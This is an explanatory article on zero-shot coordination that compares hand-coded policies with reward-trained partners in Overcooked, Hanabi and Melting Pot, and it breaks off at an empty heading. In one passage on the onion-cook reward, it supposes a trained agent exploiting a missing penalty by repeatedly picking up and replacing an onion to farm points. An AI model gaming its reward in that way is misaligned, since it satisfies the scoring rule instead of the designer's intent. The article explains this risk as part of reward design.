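# Reward specification and hand-coded policies for agents that coordinate with partners

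## What it means to code a partner and to train one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many agents share a task with others, as when a robot works beside a person or cars from different manufacturers meet at a junction. The right action then depends on what the partner does, and the designer usually cannot know the partner in advance. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without training together first.

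An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A policy can be a page of if-then statements or a neural network with many adjustable numbers. In a hand-coded policy (also called scripted, rule-based or heuristic), a person writes the rule directly as a program. Alternatively, the designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what happens at each step, and leaves the behaviour to reinforcement learning. The agent plays many games, at first more or less at random, and after each batch the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high total rewards become more likely.

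### Overcooked and Hanabi

Two games recur in research on this choice. One is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, take it out with a dish and carry it to the serving area. Both cooks then receive 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact", which picks up or puts down an object depending on the tile the cook faces. A game in their experiments lasts 400 steps.

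The kind of coordination the game needs depends on the layout. In Cramped Room, the cooks mainly have to keep out of each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the quick method is to pass onions across a central counter, which requires both cooks to understand why it helps. The five original layouts are still in use, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports results on all of them.

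Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Discarding recovers a token. The team loses a life for each wrong play, and losing the third ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify all 25 cards outright, so good players infer more from a hint than its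 literal meaning.

### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

That extra meaning is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partners share it. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. The signal worked between those agents, but a person would have no reason to read it that way.

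Some notation makes the problem exact. Let J(A, B) be the average total reward when policy A takes the first seat and policy B the second:

J(A, B) = average over games of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for slightly less. A training run for a two-player game yields a pair of policies, A₁ for the first seat and A₂ for the second. Its self-play return is the score of that pair together:

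SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

For two separate runs, A and B, the cross-play return mixes the pairs and averages over the seats. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give it as:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Researchers typically run the same training program several times from different random seeds, then compare the average self-play return with the average cross-play return over all pairs of different runs. The gap can be large. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents this way in each of the five kitchens. The agents averaged 259 points in self-play and 257 in cross-play in Cramped Room, but 163 and 59 in Counter Circuit.

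Two ideas from game theory help explain such a gap. A best response to a partner's policy B is a policy A that makes J(A, B) as large as possible. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither agent gains by changing its policy alone. If self-play settles, it settles on an equilibrium, but a cooperative game can have many. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robot cars that must swerve to avoid each other. Both swerving left and both swerving right are equilibria. Each training run settles on one at random, so cars from different runs crash half the time.

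A policy that scores highest when paired with itself may even be the wrong one to use with an unfamiliar partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play training settles on one of the nine. But nothing distinguishes those nine from one another, so two strangers who both aim for a full point match only one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can single out, they score 0.9 every time.

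A low cross-play score can reflect unfamiliar situations as well as clashing conventions. Gessler and colleagues retrained their agents, still only in self-play, but started the training games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. The gap fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, so many of the original failures came from agents meeting situations they had never seen in training. OvercookedV2, their revised version of the game, adds hidden information and chance so that experience with more situations is no longer enough.

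Changing only the random seed may also not be enough to produce an unfamiliar partner, since agents built separately by two laboratories will differ in more than the seed. Wolski and colleagues varied the details of the training program as well and found that this made almost no difference. Agents paired across runs of one version scored 4.89 points on average, and agents paired across versions scored 4.85. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one game and one training method.

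### The agent and its partners

Studies of coordination build policies for two purposes that are easily confused. One is to produce an agent to deploy, which *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the ego agent. The other is to provide partners for training or evaluating that agent. Most of these partners are artificial because people are slow and expensive.

The deployed agent should score well with any partner, whereas an artificial partner should behave as some real partner might. Real partners have odd habits, so a cook that covers the counters with onions is useful for testing the agent, even though it would be terrible to deploy.

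So a designer chooses between rules and rewards once for the agent and once for its partners, and the two choices can differ. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) used rewards to produce a pool of partners with varied preferences, trained their agent with that pool, and then tested it with hand-coded partners, models trained to imitate recorded human play, and people. An argument about one choice may not apply to the other. For example, Wang and colleagues object that rule-based partners take a lot of work to write, but their objection is about test partners and leaves open whether a deployed agent should run on rules.

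### A partner that puts onions on the counter

One of the hand-coded test partners in Yu and colleagues' study keeps putting onions on the counters. They call it "Onion Everywhere". In simplified form, a program for it could consist of five rules, of which the first that applies decides the next action:

1. If the cook holds an onion and faces an empty counter, interact, which puts the onion down.
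2. If the cook holds an onion and can reach an empty counter, step towards the nearest one.
3. If the cook's hands are empty and it faces the onion dispenser, interact, which picks up an onion.
4. If the cook's hands are empty and it can reach the dispenser, step towards it.
5. Otherwise, walk to a random free tile.

Hanabi programs also consist of if-then rules. One rule quoted in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) is to play a card if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of being playable.

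The list is short because it leaves many decisions to the programmer. "Step towards" requires a route-finding routine that can handle the other cook blocking the corridor. Choosing the "nearest" option is also a design decision. In Counter Circuit, an onion placed on a counter helps the other cook only if it is on the central one, and Yu and colleagues wrote an additional script for that kitchen that uses only the central counter. Once the designer has made these decisions, the partner is complete and needs no training.

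Language models can also write the rules. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write complete policies for Overcooked and Hanabi. Coding agents are language models with tools for writing, running and revising programs. Each policy is still a program of rules, and the language model takes no part once play begins.

To get the same cook from a reward, the designer lists events and attaches points to each. This is an event-based reward:

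| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Picking up an onion from the dispenser | 0 |
| Putting an onion on a counter | +10 |
| Picking up an onion from a counter | −10 |
| Placing an onion in a pot | −10 |
| Delivering a soup | 0 |

The points form a vector, w = (0, 10, −10, −10, 0). At every step, the game produces a vector φ with a 1 for each event that just happened and a 0 for each that didn't. The partner's reward for that step is the dot product φ·w. When the cook puts an onion on a counter, φ is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the reward is 10.

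The designer had to choose every entry in this reward, even though none specifies a route or a dispenser's location. The third entry, −10, cancels the points a cook would gain by repeatedly picking up an onion from a counter and putting it back. If that entry were zero, the cook could score 10 points every second step, or close to 2,000 points in a 400-step game, with a single onion and without increasing the number of onions on the counters.

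The designer must also decide whether to keep the game's own reward for soup. Wang and colleagues add it to the event points so that the partner does not sabotage the cooking. Yu and colleagues include it in some cases and give it a weight of zero in others. Zero is the natural choice for a partner meant only to put onions on counters.

The onion cook's best behaviour also depends on its teammate, because once it has filled the counters it earns no more reward unless the other cook clears some space. In Yu and colleagues' procedure, a second policy learns alongside the first and receives the ordinary reward for soup. Training aims for an equilibrium in which each policy is a best response to the other under its own reward. Through this training, the onion cook learns which counters to use, which way to walk and what to do when somebody is in the way, none of which the designer chose and some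 of which the designer may not like.

The points in the table are illustrative. Yu and colleagues list putting an onion on the counter among their events but leave it out of the sets of points from which they drew their partners' rewards, and Wang and colleagues give it a weight of zero. The published onion cook is a script, which Yu and colleagues kept out of training so that it would be an unfamiliar partner for their agent. Scores with this partner varied more between training methods in some kitchens than in others. In Counter Circuit, agents from four training methods averaged between 63.7 and 107.5 points with it, while in Coordination Ring, a small ring-shaped kitchen, they averaged between 109.1 and 124.0.

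### What divides the approaches

Programming the five rules and route-finder for one habit in one simple game takes an afternoon. The table of points takes minutes to write, but training a partner with it then requires a learning system and many thousands of practice games. Wang and colleagues maintain that rewards take much less effort to implement, but they support this with ratings of "high" and "low" effort and give no record of hours.

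They also say that rewards extend more easily to new settings, but that depends on what changes. If the kitchen gains tomatoes, the script needs more rules, while the reward needs another row in the table and the agent needs a new training run. If only the floor plan changes, the script may work unchanged. Yu and colleagues used Onion Everywhere in two kitchens but trained their comparison agents separately for each layout.

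A scripted agent puts onions on counters because the designer coded it to, and if it fails, the cause is a bug that someone can find. A trained policy does whatever scored well in training, which may or may not be what the designer had in mind.

Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained in self-play did much worse when paired with a model of human play than when paired with themselves. A study with real people showed the same pattern less strongly. How to measure success is also debatable. Yu and colleagues treated their human participants' opinions as the fundamental measure, ahead of the score, because a person who prefers tomato soup may deliberately play a low-scoring strategy, and an agent that helps with it will not necessarily earn more points.

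## The case for specifying rewards

The main argument for rewards is that a designer often knows what a partner should achieve but not how to achieve it. In capture the flag, each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. A designer can easily list what a good player achieves, such as recovering its own flag when an opponent drops it. To write the player as a program, the designer would also have to decide when it should attack, when it should stay at home, and how it should respond to everything the other players might do. With a reward, the designer only has to write the list, and the player learns how to act through training.

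The list is also reusable. A designer who has written code to detect ten events can get a different partner by changing the points, without writing new behaviour. This matters most for test and training partners, because a useful set needs dozens.

### How Melting Pot makes its bots

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, used this argument to build a large set of tests. Melting Pot places trained agents among unfamiliar players, called bots, and measures how well the agents do. Developers can train their agents in each game as much as they like, but the agents never meet the bots before the test. Designing a test environment from scratch is about as much work as making a new computer game. Replacing the bots in an existing game creates a new test with much less work, provided the bots are easy to make.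 The first release had about 85 test scenarios in 21 games, with two to 16 players.

Making a bot takes three steps: specification, training and quality control. For the specification, the designer starts from an idea of how the bot should behave and looks for events that would reward it. The game program reports an event whenever players affect each other or their surroundings, for example when one player zaps another or eats an apple. An event can also depend on who was involved and where it happened. All the bots in Capture the Flag learned from these points:

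| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Zapping an opponent | 1 |
| Zapping the opponent who carries the flag | 2 |
| Touching one's own dropped flag, which returns it to base | 3 |
| Picking up the opposing team's flag | 5 |
| Capturing the opposing team's flag | 25 |
| The opposing team captures the flag | −25 |

A capture is worth as much as 25 ordinary hits, so a skilled bot should mostly pursue the flag. The small rewards help at the start of training, because a bot that moves at random will hit an opponent long before it captures anything, and those points give the learning algorithm feedback.

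The agents under test have a harder problem. They see only a small image of their surroundings, 88 by 88 pixels, and receive only the game's own reward, which in Capture the Flag goes to every member of the winning team. They have to learn for themselves that picking up a flag is useful. The bots' rewards come from the game program, which has exact information about every player and object, including things outside a player's view. This difference allows Leibo and colleagues to produce competent bots for games in which ordinary training does badly. In Capture the Flag, agents trained in the ordinary way scored far below agents that had practised against the test bots themselves. In King of the Hill, which has the same rules except that teams fight over a central area, even practising against the bots was often not enough, because the bots were too strong to learn from.

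The training step has to prepare the bots for players they have never met, because the agents to be tested don't exist yet. The designers therefore include some training companions that are likely to resemble those agents. In one game, a version of rock, paper, scissors, players collect objects of the three types before challenging each other. The designers trained specialists, each rewarded for playing only one type, alongside "free" bots that received the game's ordinary reward. The free bots stood in for future test agents and typically did not appear in the final scenarios.

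To test each candidate, the designers have it play 10 to 30 games with a fixed set of other bots, only some of which trained with it. They reject any bot that doesn't seek the events it was trained to seek. Some behaviours were too hard to express as a single reward, so for these the designers trained several behaviours and joined them with a little Python code. People therefore have to specify the rewards and check the resulting bots, but nobody has to program how a bot moves or fights.

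The same reward points can also produce more than one set of bots. Leibo and colleagues trained the Capture the Flag bots with two different learning algorithms and used both sets as opponents and as unfamiliar teammates for a single agent under test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection after it had grown to more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Several scenarios can share the same bots, so there are fewer separate rewards than scenarios.

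### Partners with hidden rewards

Melting Pot's designers chose their rewards one at a time. Yu and colleagues drew theirs at random, in a method they call Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

A common way of training agents to work with unfamiliar partners has two stages. The first uses self-play to produce a pool of partners, and the second trains the final agent with partners from that pool. The partners may follow different conventions, and the pool can include earlier, less skilled versions of each. The weakness is that they all learned from the same reward, so a strategy that earns fewer points is unlikely to appear in the pool even if many people would choose it.

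Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show the problem. Customers order onion soup and tomato soup, which are each worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall. When they trained a pool of partners in the usual way, every partner cooked only onion soup, so the final agent learned to make only onion soup. If its teammate had started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot, which made a mixed soup worth no points.

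Hidden-Utility Self-Play fills half of the pool with partners that have other preferences. Its first step is to draw an event-based reward like the onion cook's, except that each number comes at random from a short list. For three kitchens that serve only onion soup, the lists are:

| Event | Possible points |
|---|---|
| Picking up an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Picking up a dish from the dispenser | 0 or 10 |
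| Picking up a finished soup from the pot | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Placing an onion in the pot | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10 or 0 |
| The game's own reward for a soup | multiplied by 0 or 1 |

These six lines allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 different rewards. Suppose a draw keeps the game's own reward and gives 10 points for picking up a finished soup, −10 for placing an onion in the pot, and zero for the other events. The resulting partner should serve soup and leave the cooking to its teammate. Swapping the 10 and the −10 should produce a partner that prepares soups and leaves the serving to its teammate. A programmer would need two sets of rules to script the same two partners. The longer list for Distant Tomato allows 34,992 combinations, although many of them lead to much the same behaviour.

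The next step trains the partner and a teammate towards an equilibrium, with the hidden reward, Rₕ, for the partner and the game's own reward, Rₜ, for the teammate. If J(A, B | R) is the average total of reward R when the teammate follows policy A and the partner follows policy B, the equilibrium satisfies two conditions:

J(A, B | Rₕ) ≥ J(A, B′ | Rₕ) for every other partner policy B′

J(A, B | Rₜ) ≥ J(A′, B | Rₜ) for every other teammate policy A′

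Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed partner policy satisfies these conditions under some hidden reward, though the proof does not limit that reward to a short list of events.

They trained 36 partners in this way for each kitchen. Different draws often produced similar partners, so the third step removes near-duplicates. For each partner i, the method counts how often each event k happens in an average game, which gives a number nₖ(i). The variety of a set of partners S is the total difference between these counts over all pairs:

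V(S) = Σ over pairs i, j in S of Σ over events k of cₖ |nₖ(i) − nₖ(j)|

The factor cₖ is one divided by the largest count for that event. Without it, frequent events such as picking up onions would outweigh rare ones such as deliveries. The method starts with one partner and repeatedly adds whichever remaining partner increases V the most, until it has 18.

Yu and colleagues then added 18 partners to the pool by training six policies to make as much soup as possible and saving each at three stages of training. Finally, they trained the agent itself, changing only its policy. In each game, the agent plays with a random member of the pool and receives the game's own reward. Its neural network has a memory, so it can judge what kind of partner it has from what that partner has done so far.

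Removing duplicate partners from the training pool improved the agent's score. Yu and colleagues tested their agents with models trained to imitate human play, and in Counter Circuit the agent averaged 107.4 points in the first seat. The score fell to 80.1 when they kept all 36 randomly rewarded partners alongside the 18 soup-makers, and to 94.0 when they left out the soup-makers. Unusual partners are useful in training, but the agent also needs practice with competent ones.

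### Tests with scripts and with people

Yu and colleagues compared their agent with agents from three other two-stage methods. All three methods vary the partners in the pool, but they train every partner for the game's own reward. Here are some of the average scores with hand-coded partners:

| Kitchen | What the hand-coded partner does | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
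| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 277.9 | 15.6 to 23.3 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, tries to deliver soup the other half | 234.6 | 164.8 to 180.4 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 317.8 | 225.8 to 282.6 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, tries to deliver soup the other half | 324.5 | 295.7 to 329.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 376.8 | 323.6 to 334.8 |
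| Counter Circuit | Puts dishes on counters | 78.5 | 53.0 to 57.2 |

The agent's 277.9 points in the first row are the most striking result. At 20 points a soup, that is about 14 soups per game, while the other agents managed about one. The hand-coded partner never delivers anything. To do well, the agent has to leave the onions alone and serve the tomato soups, which agents that had only been paired with onion cooks could not do.

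This result needs some care, because the designers anticipated a preference for tomatoes when they chose the rewards that could be drawn for each partner. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato could earn 0, 10 or 20 points, whereas picking up an onion could earn −5, 0 or 5. Tomato-loving partners were therefore likely to appear in the pool, although the hand-coded partner was even more extreme. Yu and colleagues measured how far each partner's event counts were from those of the most similar other partner, and the average distance in this kitchen was 1.90 for the scripts and 0.70 for the trained partners. The test therefore shows that the agent coped with a stronger form of a preference its designers had anticipated, but not how it would cope with one they had overlooked.

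The human study had 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens, and more than 90 per cent had never played Overcooked. Yu and colleagues slowed the agents to roughly human speed because people in earlier trials had disliked partners much faster than themselves. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents for as long as they liked and ranked them by helpfulness. They then played 24 games, trying to score as highly as possible.

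In the free play, people preferred the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring. The scores from the later games were more mixed. In Counter Circuit, the agent averaged 158.0 and 155.2 points in the two seats, compared with 136.9 and 134.5 for the best of the other agents, a difference of about one soup per game. It also did clearly better in Many Orders, with 384.3 and 380.7 points against at most 334.2 for the others. There it averaged 5.64 soups per game from the middle pot, which the other agents mostly didn't use. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all four agents scored about the same.

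In Distant Tomato, where the scripted test had shown the largest advantage, the agent did not score highest with people. It averaged 331.6 and 305.9 points, while the best of the other agents averaged 351.3 and 320.5. The instruction to score highly probably explains much of this, because onion soup is the better strategy in that kitchen and a person who wants points can cook onions along with the agent. The agent still helped with tomatoes. It correctly added them to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, which the other three agents never did, and it spoiled fewer tomato soups. The study gives good evidence that people found the agent helpful but weaker evidence about scores, since it had 12 people per kitchen and large differences between games.

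### Generating partners for tests

Random rewards can also be used to create partners for testing agents, as Wang and colleagues do in ZSC-Eval. They object to the usual practice of testing an agent with other self-play agents, because these tend to resemble its training partners. They also found that models of human play show a narrow range of behaviour.

A test partner in ZSC-Eval has the reward

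r + φ·w, with every |wₖ| ≤ 20 and at most three wₖ different from zero

where r is the game's own reward and φ·w adds up the event points as before. The limits keep the partners reasonable. A partner with points for ten events at once might behave in ways that no real partner would, while one with two or three preferences is usually easy to understand. A typical partner might dislike handling onions and like collecting soups. As in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, each partner trains alongside a teammate that receives only the game's own reward. The teammate becomes an approximate best response to that partner, and ZSC-Eval uses it twice more.

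It is first used to choose the partners. The procedure generates up to 194 candidates for a kitchen and discards any that cannot deliver a soup when paired with their best response. From the rest, it selects up to 30 whose best responses differ as much as possible. Comparing the partners' own behavior would be less useful, because one cook may stand still and another walk in circles, yet the right way to play with either may be to do all the work alone. An agent that can handle one can probably handle the other, so including both would test the same skill twice.

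To measure variety, Wang and colleagues represent each best response as a vector, θᵢ, of event counts from its games. They put the dot products Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ·θⱼ in a matrix and calculate its determinant, which is larger when the vectors point in more different directions. Suppose there are two events and three best responses, with vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first two have a dot product of 0.8, so their determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The determinant for the first and third is 1, so ZSC-Eval would rank that pair higher. Two identical vectors would have a determinant of zero. There are far too many possible sets of 30 to check, so the procedure samples sets at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best it finds. It then adds earlier versions of the chosen partners, which earn about half as much with the best response, to represent less skilled players.

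ZSC-Eval also uses the best responses to scale scores, dividing the tested agent's score with a partner by the best response's score with the same partner. An agent that earns 30 points with a clumsy cook, when the most possible is about 40, gets 0.75. An agent that earns 100 with a skilled cook, when 200 is possible, gets only 0.5, despite its higher raw score.

Wang and colleagues compared the results of these tests with results from games with people. They had usable data from 145 participants, who played with seven agents in each of two kitchens. They compared the rankings of five of the training methods using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around zero when they are unrelated. In Counter Circuit, the correlation with the ranking from games with people was 1.00 for ZSC-Eval, 0.60 for models of human play, and 0.10 for self-play agents. In Coordination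 Ring, it was 0.90 for both ZSC-Eval and models of human play, and 0.70 for self-play agents.

These figures are encouraging, but a ranking of only five methods contains little information. A correlation of 0.90 means that two adjacent methods swapped places. Here, ZSC-Eval ranked Hidden-Utility Self-Play second, while people ranked it third. ZSC-Eval might favour this method because its agents train with partners made in nearly the same way as ZSC-Eval's test partners. However, the models of human play made the same swap, and people ranked Hidden-Utility Self-Play first in Counter Circuit, so the similarity doesn't seem to have distorted the results much.

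The procedure also works in a football game where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. Wang and colleagues gave points for passing, catching and shooting, and varied how much a goal was worth. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 0.20 on the ratio to the best response, while those trained by the other methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

Researchers still use both ZSC-Eval's procedure and Melting Pot's bots. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied agents that see only a small area around themselves. For a version of Overcooked, they took the events and the limit of three preferences from ZSC-Eval. They drew 60 sets of points and selected 12 partners by the variety of their best responses. For a second cooking game, they wrote a new list of nine events in three groups. Each event in a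 group could earn either positive or negative points, which gives 2³ = 8 partners per group and 24 in all, and they again kept 12. Their third test used three of Melting Pot's official bots. They also ran a study in which 66 people played the second cooking game with three agents. The agent that had scored highest with the reward-trained partners also scored highest with people, and people ranked it first most often.

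There are current alternatives to reward-trained partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* evaluates agents through cross-play, with a model of human play and with real people. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) discusses Hidden-Utility Self-Play as earlier work on producing varied training partners.

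### What the designer still has to supply

Both groups of researchers acknowledge that somebody who knows the game has to choose the events. Some events are simple, such as picking up an onion, but others take a good deal of reasoning to define. Yu and colleagues include an event for usefully picking up a dish, which counts only if there are no dishes on the counters and the players are holding fewer dishes than there are soups cooking or ready. They call another event a "catastrophic" placement, which means adding an ingredient that makes a pot worthless when it could still have earned points. A programmer has to write these conditions as rules, much as for a scripted cook, but the rules only label a move good or bad after it has happened, and every partner can share them.

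A list of events can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues say that designers need a comprehensive understanding of the task and can hardly foresee every situation that will matter once an agent is in use. If an event is left off the list, no choice of points can directly reward or punish it, and the random draws will cover only preferences about the listed events. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models could help write the rewards, and Yu and colleagues suggest learning them from data.

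The other limit is computation. In the settings that Yu and colleagues list, each of the 36 partners with random rewards trains for 10 million steps, for a total of 360 million steps, or 900,000 games, per kitchen. Half of the partners are then discarded. The final agent needs another 100 million steps, and varied partners make its training less stable because what works with one may fail with the next. When Yu and colleagues ran only 50 or 100 games in parallel, training broke down in three of the five kitchens, so they ran 300. They propose reusing parts of already trained policies, or using records of human play to focus the random rewards on preferences that people actually have.

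## The case for hand-coded policies

A hand-coded policy can play as soon as somebody has written it, and anyone who can read the program can find out why it chose a move. A programmer can also look up the conventions that human players have worked out and write them into the policy, whereas nothing in self-play leads an agent to those conventions.

### Conventions that people already use

Will, who plays Hanabi and programs a bot for it, gives a simple example in the blog post *Hanabi*. Early in a game, a partner who receives a hint of "1" knows that at least one of the hinted cards is playable. Proving that the others are safe too would take several colour hints. Players learn to play all of them anyway, because they trust their teammates to step in if one is unsafe.

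The H-Group, an online community of players, has built a system out of agreements like this. Its *Beginner's Guide* takes about an hour to read, and its *Summary / Cheat Sheet* lists the most common conventions.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Cathy take turns in that order. The red stack has reached 2 and the other four stacks stand at 1. Nobody has given a hint about any card in Bob's or Cathy's hand, which Alice sees as follows:

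| | Newest | | | | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | red 3 | blue 4 | yellow 1 | green 3 | purple 4 |
| Cathy | green 4 | red 4 | yellow 3 | blue 1 | purple 5 |

Alice hints red to Cathy. The hint points out only the red 4, which isn't playable yet because the red 3 is missing.

Under the H-Group's conventions, every hint has one card as its focus. A player's chop is her oldest unhinted card, the one she would normally discard next. If a hint touches the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the leftmost newly hinted card. Cathy's chop is the purple 5, so the focus of a red hint is the red 4. A hint that misses the chop is normally a "play clue", which means that the focus is playable, or will be once teammates have played the cards that come before it.

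Bob sees the red 4 in Cathy's hand and knows that someone must have the red 3. Alice can't see her own cards, so she must be promising a card in Bob's hand. If Bob had a hinted card that could be the red 3, he would play it, which the H-Group calls a prompt. He has none, so he plays his leftmost unhinted card without knowing what it is, and it is the red 3. This is a finesse. Until now, Cathy might have thought that she had the red 3, but she infers from Bob's play that she has the red 4, and she plays it.

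Cathy has played a card instead of discarding one, so she still holds the purple 5, and the deck has only one copy of it. On Alice's next turn, she hints "5" to Cathy. The hint is a "save clue" because it touches Cathy's chop, so Cathy keeps the card. She can't rule out that it is the red 5, which has just become playable, but the H-Group ranks saving a 5 above the other meanings of the hint.

### From conventions to a program

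These conventions are already close to a program. In simplified form, a bot could read every hint with five rules, in this order:

1. If the hint touches the receiver's chop, take the chop as the focus. Otherwise, take the leftmost newly hinted card.
2. If the focus is the chop, and it could be a 5 or a 2 that needs saving or the last copy of a useful card, the receiver keeps it.
3. Otherwise, if the focus could be the next card on a stack and no teammate has a missing card to play first, the receiver plays it.
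4. If a card before the focus is missing, a player with a hinted card that could be the missing one plays that card.
5. If no hinted card fits, the player who must have the missing card plays their leftmost unhinted card.

Under the H-Group conventions, players always consider prompts before finesses. If Bob held an older card that Alice had once hinted as red, he would play that card instead of his newest one, so Alice would have to check whether he holds one before giving the hint. A bot can choose its own hints by running the same rules from each partner's side to predict what that partner would do.

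Will develops will-hanabi-bot, a rule-based bot for playing with people online. It is deterministic, so it always makes the same move in the same situation. It supports levels 1 to 11 of the H-Group's conventions and two other systems, and a player can switch between them with a command. The bot can cope with some poor play, but its partners have to follow the chosen conventions, and it doesn't learn during a game.

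Part of the program counts cards, which has nothing to do with conventions. Will explains in *Empathy in Hanabi* that the bot keeps a list of what each card could be, given what all the players know. When every copy of a card is accounted for, the bot crosses that card off the other lists. It also looks for groups, as in a sudoku. Suppose the lists for one of Alice's cards and one of Bob's both read "red 5 or green 5". There is only one copy of each, so no other card can be either. If Alice sees that Bob has the green 5, she knows hers is the red 5, and Bob can work out his card from hers in the same way. Checking every possible group would take too long, so the bot only considers unknown cards that have received a hint or have at most five possibilities left. Will estimates that this counting takes about a quarter of the bot's running time.

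In two-player games, Chirra and colleagues paired the Will-Hanabi bot with policies from four training methods. They set the bot to Level 1, the H-Group's first level. Off-belief learning, which appears twice in the table, is a training method that restricts what an agent can infer from its partner's past moves.

| Policy | With itself | With policies from other runs of the same method | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
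|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with extra randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, first version | 24.12 | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, second version | 24.35 | 24.32 | 5.56 |
| Will-Hanabi bot | 21.05 | – | – |

The second row is the best evidence for written conventions. Policies trained with this method averaged 24.43 points out of 25 with partners from other training runs. The method had therefore solved the problem of separate runs settling on different conventions, but its policies had still not found the H-Group's conventions.

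The same scores also count against the bot, since it understood its partners no better than they understood it. Not all human play follows H-Group conventions, either. Chirra and colleagues also tested the policies with bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people, and the first version of off-belief learning averaged 19.70 with those bots.

A hand-coded convention can also be unlike the ones people use. In "hat-guessing" strategies for five players, each hand has a number from 0 to 7 that stands for its best move, such as playing the first card or discarding the third. The player giving a hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands and takes the remainder after division by 8. The hint can go to any of four players and be about colour or rank, which gives eight ways to signal the remainder. Each partner subtracts the numbers for the other three partners' hands, which it can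 see, and is left with its own. This is extremely efficient, but a partner who takes the hint literally learns almost nothing. According to Will, even players who like conventions tend to disapprove of this one.

### Scripts as tests

A script can also be a useful test partner because its behaviour is predictable. In software engineering, a unit test checks that one part of a program gives the right result in a particular situation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) proposes similar tests for agents that work with people. The designer looks for unusual situations and unusual partner behaviour, then tests whether the agent responds sensibly. The paper uses a set of these tests in Overcooked to compare three ways of making agents more robust. The tests revealed effects that average rewards generally did not.

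An average score can hide a rare failure. Suppose one partner in a hundred stops in a doorway, and the agent waits behind it for the rest of the game. The agent's average score falls by at most 1 per cent, but a script that always stops in the doorway exposes the problem every time. The designer also knows what the script will do and can define a sensible response in advance.

Yu and colleagues later used hand-coded onion and tomato scripts as test partners, although they measured the agent's score and did not set a pass mark. Chirra and colleagues came closer to a unit test in 2026, when they checked whether policies used the finesse in three-player Hanabi. They searched 1,000 deals for turns on which a simple finesse was available. Plain self-play policies never gave the required hint. The Will-Hanabi bot gave it 56.5 per cent of the time, and in 48 per cent of all opportunities it gave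 the hint and both teammates then played the right cards. These opportunities came up on only 0.35 per cent of the bot's turns, so the average score would be a poor measure of whether a policy could use the finesse.

Some of Melting Pot's test bots use a short script to switch between trained behaviours. One group cooperates until other players have defected against them a set number of times, then defects for the rest of the game. A designer can easily write that condition, and it tests whether an agent can keep a partner's trust.

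Scripts only test what somebody thought of, however, and an agent can pass them all and still fail with an ordinary partner.

### The Melting Pot contest

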